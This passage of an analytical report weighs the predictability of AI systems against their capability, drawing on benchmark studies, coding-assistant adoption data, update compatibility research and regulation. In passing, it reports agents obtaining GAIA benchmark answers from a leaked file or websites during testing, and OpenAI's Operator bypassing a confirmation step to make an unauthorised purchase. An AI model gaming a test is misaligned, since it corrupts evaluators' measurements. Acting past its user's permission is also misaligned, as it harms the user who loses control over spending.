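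According to Princeton's dashboard, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. That depends on the version of GPT-5.2 used for comparison, because the dashboard covers both the ordinary version and one with a higher reasoning setting. The ordinary version scored 0.72 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.79, but most of that gain came from coping with injected faults. Consistency and predictability each rose by only about 0.02.

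Four outside readers found a mistake in the preprint's formula. It gave a consistency of 0 to every task unless its runs all succeeded or all failed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The final paper uses the formula above, which gives four successes out of five a score of 0.36. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers during the test, from a file left in their working directory or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. It blocked access to both before producing the final results, which are therefore a better guide than the preprint's figures.

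### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

The concern that better models might be harder to rely on predates current agents. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of language models on addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks that involved rearranging information, all graded by how hard people expect them to be. Several of these researchers also worked on the proposal that predictability should come first.

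Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, answered more questions correctly and avoided far fewer. Early models often gave no real answer to a question they could not handle, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer, and the people checking the answers often missed the mistake. Questions that were harder for humans were generally harder for the models too. But the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to trust the answers without checking, because even the strongest models sometimes failed on easy questions. The models therefore had no equivalent of the form readers' printed forms, a class of task that a clerk could safely hand over.

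The *Nature* study covers models up to the GPT-4 generation, now long out of date, and the fall in avoidance has turned out to be reversible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that standard training and testing reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

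The newer model was much safer to rely on because it abstained more often when it lacked an answer, although it had no more knowledge than the older one. Developers can train for this behavior directly. The result counts against the view that larger models must become less reliable, but it doesn't support the view that greater capability makes models more predictable.

### How the usable task shrinks when users want more certainty

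METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures performance by the length of task an agent can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each agent's success against task length, measured in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

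Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first report, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% therefore required tasks a quarter as long. On a curve of this shape, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. If the curve held at higher success rates, 90% success would require tasks of under seven minutes, and 99% would require tasks of about 36 seconds. These last two figures are extrapolations, and a few badly written tasks in the set would spoil any attempt to measure them.

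A model can have a longer 50% horizon than another model but a shorter 80% horizon. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead on the 50% horizon, which is the usual measure, but slightly behind for a user who wanted 80% success. METR warned at the time that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from under two hours to over 20 hours, because it had too few long tasks. It has since changed its tasks and revised its estimates.

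METR also cautions that its tasks have clearer instructions than most real work and can be scored automatically, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person an hour. A horizon also does not measure predictability. As with the two form readers, an agent that succeeds half the time on every one-hour task has the same 50% horizon as one that always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest.

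But over the whole period that METR first studied, the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon. This is good evidence for one version of the objection. Newer models are much more likely to succeed at a task of a given length, so an error that was common two years ago may now be rare.

### Is reliability redundant once agents are good enough?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can safely claim full confidence. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group than for another. But they call the argument "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two agents with the same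 accuracy can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use.

They are right about agents with equal accuracy, as the two form readers illustrate. But they understate how much higher accuracy improves consistency, even before it reaches 100%. An agent with 99% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.96, however randomly it fails. Harder benchmarks do not change this for someone whose tasks stay the same. If errors do little harm, an office that processes the same kind of form every year can wait for a better program.

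The objection is weaker for people who give agents longer and harder tasks as the agents improve. Their tasks stay near the limit of what agents can do, where failures remain common and the Princeton results apply most directly. The objection is also weaker where errors are expensive. An airline whose agent handles 10,000 bookings with 99% accuracy still has 100 mistakes to find. To find them without checking every booking, the airline needs good discrimination from the agent or an assessor, but on GAIA the agents' discrimination did not improve with accuracy.

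## AI coding assistants and the argument from adoption

Programmers adopted AI coding assistants, which write and edit code from plain-language instructions, within a few years, although nobody could predict which suggestions would contain a mistake. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its annual survey that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of developers who trust AI output fell from about 40% to about 30%, according to the site's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*.

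Use has kept growing since. In the 2025 survey 47% of respondents used AI tools daily, and by 2026 more than 70% of developers did, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). These figures show only a rough trend. Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, and that the site reworded its question about AI in 2026.

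### The case for putting performance first

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose rather than what they say. Developers say they distrust AI coding assistants, but they keep using them. They see the mistakes first-hand and know how much trouble those mistakes cause in their own work. Anyone who thinks predictability should come first has to explain why so many experienced users have misjudged their own interests.

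Waiting for predictability also delays the benefits of AI. He et al. found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company that waits a year for a more predictable tool loses a year's gains and starts learning a year later. Delay does even more harm when a product might prevent injuries, as supporters of driverless cars argue.

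A developer that holds a product back may not reduce the number of unpredictable systems in use, because customers can buy from a competitor. The cautious company then has less money for safety research and less influence over the industry's standards. Rivals release similar products in quick succession. An essay in Observer from Campfire, which builds AI for accounting, lists Meta, OpenAI and Google as having announced three agents that can act on a user's behalf, all within a few months in 2026.

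Finally, wide use may be the way to make a system predictable. Suppose a fault appears in one task out of 10,000. A laboratory that runs 1,000 test tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A product that handles a million tasks a day produces about 100 examples a day, enough for someone to start looking for what they have in common. On this view, a developer who holds a system back until it is predictable keeps assessors from getting the data they would learn from.

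### How much the tools have added

The argument from delay depends on the size of the benefits. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is merged into the shared code. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as created by AI.

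AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. But they regard the company as a near-ideal case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Its bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

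More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. However, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that other people can install) rose by 30%.

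Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and prepare the release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. The measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and count equally, the standard formula for output is

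Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, and the paper's model links several such stages, but the example shows why a large gain in coding can lead to a small gain in finished software.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. These data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where some of the benefit may lie.

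*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. The share of firms scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller firms. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but the share who credited it with any effect on their company's operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That share does not measure how much each company gained, so the benefits could have grown at firms that already had some.

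People may also misjudge their own productivity. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, which Dubach describes, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools are now out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to how much time AI saves today. It still weakens the argument from users' choices, because it shows that experienced people can keep using a tool that slows them down.

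### Why unpredictable code can be cheap to use

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an inconsistent coding assistant is annoying but not dangerous when a programmer reviews each suggestion. Programmers can also run automatic tests on new code before they merge it, and they can usually undo a change afterward. As long as these safeguards work, unpredictability mostly wastes time.

A simple calculation shows how far this favours performance. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change by hand and 15 minutes to review an assistant's draft, and 70% of the drafts are usable. The review catches every bad draft, and the programmer then writes that change by hand. On average, a change takes

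15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes

The assistant saves time as long as more than a quarter of its drafts are usable, even if nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

The company could reduce the average to 21 minutes by switching to a better assistant whose drafts are usable 90% of the time, even if its failures are just as hard to foresee. Alternatively, it could keep the old assistant and use a perfect forecast of which changes the assistant will get wrong. The programmer would write those changes by hand straight away and review the drafts of the rest, for an average of 28.5 minutes. So if people review every draft anyway, the gain in performance is worth much more than the gain in predictability.

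The answer changes if the forecast is good enough for the programmer to merge the good drafts without reading them. The average then falls to 18 minutes, which is faster than with the more capable assistant. Predictability is therefore most valuable to a company that wants to stop reviewing everything. Many companies will probably want to, given the review bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe. They expect it to ease if AI tools produce better code that needs less review, but a reliable forecast of which changes need review would also help.

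### Review that cannot keep pace

The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review without such a forecast. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Since the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

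The remaining reviews were also less detailed. The share of pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. AI took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these automated reviewers.

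So far there is little sign of damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. This supports putting performance first, because it suggests the code was good enough to need less reading. But these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

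Open-source projects also have gaps in review, even though anyone can inspect their code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote alone.

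*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. When a pull request showed no trace of AI, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The same developers had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so the agents explain at most part of the difference.

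Thinner review also weakens the claim that wide use will supply the data for better predictions. An assessor needs data on which outputs were good and which were bad, and an approval without comment is weak evidence of either. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests with a human comment still grew by about two thirds, because the total grew so much. But the number that nobody had examined grew far faster, and those may contain the failures an assessor most needs to learn from.

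When an agent works unattended, there may be no review. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bypassed the confirmation step and bought something without its user's permission. Developers seem to have recognized the difference between such agents and tools whose output they review. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 14% used AI agents daily and 87% worried about the accuracy of their output. Agents were also newer and sometimes expensive, so caution may not be the only reason for their low use. The McKinsey figures show that large firms have since adopted them quickly.

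### What 80,000 users worry about

Worries about errors extend well beyond programmers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that a version of the company's Claude model conducted with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude then sorted their answers into categories. The most common concern was unreliability, which about 27% of respondents raised, compared with 22% who mentioned jobs and the economy.

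Respondents also described large benefits. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they most wanted from it, 81% said yes. Half mentioned saving time, although almost a fifth worried that the savings were illusory, for example because they had to check the output. While 22% said that AI helped them make better decisions, 37% said that its unreliability hindered good decisions. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, but lawyers were also the group most likely to report better decisions.

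This is evidence that unpredictability is a problem for users, but it doesn't show that they would put predictability first. Anthropic's category includes plain inaccuracy, which better performance would reduce. One American respondent complained more specifically that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong forces people to treat everything as suspect, a permanent "fact-check tax". That person lacks a way to tell good answers from bad, which the Princeton team measured as discrimination. But a system that was almost never wrong would also solve the problem.

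The sample probably understates the concern because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it consisted of active users who found Claude useful enough to keep using. People who gave up because of its errors would not be included. However, respondents could name several concerns, and unreliability was not the main one for many who mentioned it. About 12% worried that developers restrict AI too much.

### When the most capable setup came last

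In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes a test of whether buyers who want performance should choose the most capable model. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. They built a system of AI agents that investigates invoice errors and passes the cases it cannot resolve to a person. They ran different combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices.

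The premium setup, which used the strongest reasoning model, resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without human help. A budget setup resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure occurred at the step where the system weighed five competing rules to decide whether two invoices were duplicates. According to Teo, the strongest model hesitated over borderline cases that simpler models just flagged.

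The premium setup failed on only four invoices, so the ranking could easily be luck. If the premium and mid-priced setups were equally good, and each was equally likely to lose on any invoice where their results differed, one of them would have all four losses one time in eight. Teo accepts that the sample is small and that the invoices contained clearly defined errors. A more capable model might do better on the ambiguous cases that people find hardest.

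Even if the ranking is right, it does not show that predictability matters more than performance. The mid-priced setup performed best on this job, so a buyer who cared only about performance would have chosen it. The result is a reason to test a model on the work it will do rather than rely on its general reputation. The test also supports a better argument for predictability, which Teo does not make. All the failures came in duplicate detection, so the company could send doubtful duplicates to a person and let any of the setups handle the rest.

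Campfire's essay in Observer goes further, arguing that business software should often give AI less freedom to reason. Its example is a company that wants the same taxi expense put in the same category all 500 times. Campfire therefore has a model write code that does the accounting instead of judging each transaction itself. People can test the code once, and it gives the same result every time on the same data. This is a sensible way to bring the safeguards of programming into accounting. But Campfire sells such a system, and the essay offers no test results for its claims that its own small model slightly beats the leading commercial ones and that a newer model did worse than its predecessor. The essay is therefore better evidence that a vendor expects predictability to sell than that predictability should take priority over performance.

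### Does adoption settle the question?

Some people who use coding assistants did not choose them. He and colleagues point out that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. In such companies, adoption reflects what managers want and may not reflect what programmers, who deal with the errors, would choose.

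Even a free choice shows only how people rank the available options. Most developers chose an unpredictable assistant over writing more of the code themselves. They could not choose a slightly weaker assistant that reliably marked its doubtful suggestions, because on current evidence models cannot do that well. Their choice therefore shows that capability is worth having without predictability, but not how much capability they would give up for better warnings. A company could find out by offering its staff both kinds of tool and seeing which they used for which tasks.

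An assistant's mistakes can also harm people other than the buyer. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion loses some time, but if the mistake gets past review, people who had no part in the decision to use AI may lose data or money when they use the software.

Competition gives a company a good reason not to hold back alone, but it does not show that the industry as a whole is better off putting performance first. Each company might prefer that all of them meet a minimum level of predictability, but be unable to meet it alone without falling behind competitors. If so, the pressure to release early is a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

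The adoption of coding assistants counts against requiring a strict minimum of predictability for every use. If regulators had kept the assistants off the market until someone could forecast their errors, programmers would have lost a tool that many find useful and whose mistakes they can usually catch and reverse. But their choice to use it is weak evidence about agents whose work nobody checks. A company that bought an assistant to draft code, and now lets it merge changes unread, cannot cite the assistant's success at drafting as evidence that unread merges are safe.

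## Updates that improve a system but upset its users' expectations

People who use an AI system every day learn where it tends to fail. A programmer may notice that a coding assistant writes good tests but mishandles dates, and so read only the date code closely. That knowledge applies to one version of the assistant. A better version succeeds more often on average, but the programmer's rule about what to check may stop working. An update can therefore raise performance while lowering predictability, at least for existing users.

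### An experiment with a fallible assistant

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in a game. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to inspect box-like objects of different shapes, colours and sizes. For each object, an AI assistant named Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

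Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A worker who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as one who always chose "compute". To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed. The researchers set the correct labels at random, so nobody could get better at inspecting the objects, but Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full account of the work, shows that workers learn such a pattern more easily if it involves few features and has no random exceptions.

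Each worker labelled 150 objects. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the mistakes kept the same pattern. For a second group, the pattern narrowed, for example from all blue squares to only small ones, so Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

The second group did better than workers whose Marvin never changed. The third group did worse than those workers, even though its Marvin was more accurate, because its members had to learn a new pattern. Their results dropped after the update and then levelled off.

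The payments help to explain why. Someone who knew the first pattern perfectly earned 3.2 cents per object on average, and could earn 3.4 cents after learning the new one. Over the remaining 75 objects, that is a gain of 15 cents. Accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, more than the entire gain from the update.

Over a longer period, workers would earn more with the update. At a gain of 0.2 cents per object, a worker needs 80 objects to recover the cost of each mistake. If learning the new pattern takes ten mistakes, the worker is better off after 800 objects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse for a while, but not that the team will stay worse. A hospital that handles thousands of similar cases between updates may benefit overall, while one whose supplier changes the system every few weeks may never handle enough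 cases between updates to make up for the early mistakes.

### Counting and penalising new errors

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that depend on the software still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users' expectations with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the office with the print-only form reader installs an update that reads 90 forms in 100 correctly instead of 80. The new version can read handwriting, but it misreads ten of the 80 printed forms. Its compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. The clerk still sends handwritten forms to a colleague and accepts the program's reading of the printed ones, so ten errors now go uncaught where there were none before.

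An update can get a high score and still do harm, because the score counts new errors but doesn't measure whether they fall on cases the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital after they go home. The program is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Even if all those mistakes are new, out of every 100 patients the new version still gets at least 93 of the 95 that the old one got right, so the score cannot fall below about 0.979.

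To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and compared the two. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, or whether a patient would die in hospital. The ranking score in the table is calculated like the discrimination score for AI agents, but it pairs, for example, borrowers who failed to repay with borrowers who repaid.

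| Type of classifier | Task | Old ranking score | New ranking score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

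Every new classifier ranked people better, but in the worst case the new classifier got wrong 60% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. Better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct yes-or-no answers, because the ranking score ignores where a classifier sets the cutoff between yes and no. In that worst case, the new classifier could have a higher success rate only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time, so a doctor who acted on the yes-or-no answers may not have seen any improvement. The old classifiers had also learned from very few examples, which makes large differences less surprising.

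Bansal and colleagues then changed how the new classifier learns. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the truth. They added a penalty, D:

L_c = L + λD

D is the same loss, but counted only on the examples that the old version got right. Those examples have a weight of 1 + λ in training, and all others have a weight of 1. If λ is 1, a new error on an example the old version got right counts twice as much as an old error left unfixed. The developer who sets λ is choosing how much performance to trade for compatibility.

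On all three tasks, the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but further gains reduced it more. Two other penalties, which trained the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old probabilities were less accurate. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), fitted the penalty to each user. Choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, though the gains varied widely between users.

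Developers could instead explain each update to users, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Updates may come too often, and it may be impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand.

These 2019 results concern small classifiers and a game in which the AI's errors followed a simple rule, such as "blue and square". Today's language models do many kinds of work, and their errors seldom follow such simple rules. Users still act on what they believe about a model, however. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand a decision to an AI if they believed it would be right. This held for grammar, travel and image questions, most strongly for grammar. The study did not replace the AI partway through, so it does not replicate the 2019 result, but it does suggest that a mistaken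 belief about a new version would affect which tasks people give it.

An update can upset only expectations that users have formed. If those expectations were wrong, a less compatible update may do less damage than one did in the game, because users have less knowledge to lose.

### People judge AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested how accurate users' expectations are. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to adults on a research website. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and the average person solved 67%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it, since ChatGPT failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

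The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but participants were poor at predicting which problems it would fail. They assumed that ChatGPT would struggle where people do, so they put the chance at about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest.

Someone who said 82% for every problem would have a Brier score of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. Participants said exactly 100% in 43% of their forecasts. If ChatGPT failed on those problems as often as on the rest, these forecasts would average 0.18, which is worse. Saying 65% for a hard problem would score about the same. Participants scored worse because they tried to tell the problems apart with a cue that did not work.

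The same assumption affected how people learned from examples. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than those who saw it fail a hard one, and those who saw it solve a hard problem raised theirs more than those who saw it solve an easy one. This reasoning works for judging people, since a student who cannot do simple sums will probably fail at algebra. But it misled participants about ChatGPT, whose failures on easy problems did not mean it was bad at hard ones.

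Dreyfuss and Raux use a mathematical model to study how such a person decides how much work to give an AI. The person sums up the AI in a single number, its ability. If the AI beats people at one kind of task, the person concludes that it has more ability and so must be better at the other kind too. In the model, someone who fully makes this assumption never settles on dividing the work, even when that would be best, and instead gives the AI all of it or none.

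Real people did better than the model predicts. In another experiment, the AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, participants decided who should solve ten problems of each kind. When the AI had a human name and logo, 34% of participants gave it all the problems, while 55% correctly gave it only the hard ones. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% gave it all the problems and 73% gave it only the hard ones.

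Only 117 people took part in this version. In an earlier version with 309 people, the black-box presentation also made participants less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best division. The researchers think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard.

Giving the AI every problem also did little harm here. The AI alone solves 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, while the best division solves 14.4. Too little trust would have done more harm, because giving the AI no problems would have lowered the average to 10.1.

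In a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents, Dreyfuss and Raux found a case of too little trust. They showed the parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install one or from advice on baby food, but the baby food advice looks much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost about 75% more trust than those who saw the more reasonable ones, and 39% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful. An update that removed many ordinary errors but left a few bizarre ones could therefore lose users' trust even though it improved the system.

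### Predictable to a model but not to its users

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and how difficult people find a task is not always such a poor guide to a model's errors. Users relied on difficulty with GPT-3.5, where it did not help. It was a useful guide in the *Nature* study of language models, but Zhou and colleagues note that people made poor use of it when they looked for errors.

This creates a gap in the argument that predictability supports trust. If an assessor can foresee a system's failures but its user cannot, the system is predictable by Zhou and colleagues' definition, yet the user's trust may still be misplaced. A company that wants users to trust its system for the right tasks has to measure how well users predict its failures, or show them the assessor's warnings and check that they act on those warnings. The black-box result suggests that the company can also make some progress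 just by changing how it presents the system, without reducing its performance.

### What happens when companies replace a model

Companies that build products on a language model face a similar problem, because their engineers write instructions and tests to suit one model's behavior. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, conducted by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working product within the past year while keeping the rest of the application.

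Among those who had switched models, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the switch itself, and 36% said it took over a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either saw performance fall and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model.

Marshall does not give the number of respondents. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes a June survey in the same series with 101 respondents, who chose to take part. If the October survey was about the same size, only about 47 people answered the questions about replacing a model, and the 70% could be off by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. The October survey also left out companies that avoided a change because they expected it to be difficult, and did not cover why companies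 had switched or which parts they had to rework.

The people Marshall interviewed help explain the extra work. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, which stores and manages companies' files, said that engineers tailor their software to one model and that a new one may act differently. PayPal had trained a model further on its own examples but decided to do less of this because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. An executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork said he would happily switch models midway through a coding challenge but would probably keep the existing one in a working product.

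This is some evidence that businesses value a model whose behaviour they know, even when a more capable one is available. As with the invoice agents, though, performance alone might explain the choice, because the new model did worse in many of these companies' applications. Unlike the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game, engineers can also run the old tests on a new model and find many of the new errors before any customer sees it.

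Ordinary chatbot users usually have no such chance. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with little warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warm tone. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that withdrawing the models so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

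The protest is weaker evidence for predictability than it may seem, because people who preferred GPT-4o's tone were complaining that the new model performed worse at something they valued. A fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made the model look less capable on its first day. But the users who had lost a working routine had the same problem as the third group in the game. Advance notice or a period with both models would have helped them without delaying the better one.

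### Approving changes before they happen

American medical device law offers a way to improve a system while keeping expectations stable. A company normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a program that looks for fractures in X-rays on new images can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

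The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company intends to make. It might plan to retrain the fracture program so that it misses fewer fractures, or to make it work with images from another manufacturer's machine.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the program and test it, what results the new version must achieve, and how the company will release the update and inform users.
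- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot use a plan to finish an inadequate product later. If a retrained version fails the protocol's tests, the company cannot release it under the plan. A new purpose, such as looking for tumours instead of fractures, also needs a new review. The law remains in force in 2026. The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another way to meet the law's requirements. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company has to follow it to avoid a new review.

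The rule sets a minimum level of predictability for changes to a device, but it does not require anyone to foresee which X-rays the program will misread. A new version could therefore meet its target for average accuracy and still begin to miss small wrist fractures, which radiologists had learned to trust it to find. A company can reduce this risk by setting a separate accuracy target for each part of the body, or by requiring a minimum compatibility score on a fixed set of old X-rays. It can also tell radiologists where the new version is weaker.

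A plan can cover only changes that the company can describe and test in advance. This suits a program with one job, whose improvements are mostly similar to earlier ones, but it would suit a general-purpose chatbot much less well. A new chatbot model may improve at hundreds of tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and users would have to wait for a new review to benefit.

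## Liability under the European Union's new product rules

The FDA reviews a planned change before it reaches patients, whereas liability law applies after someone has suffered harm and a court has to decide who pays. Zhou and colleagues argue that liability depends on predictability, because people are at fault only for risks that somebody could have foreseen. The European Union's new product liability directive is a good test of this claim because people who sue under it do not have to show that anyone was careless. The directive covers AI systems that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

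### Foreseeing a kind of harm

In law, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. They must usually pay for the resulting harm if a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. The details differ between countries.

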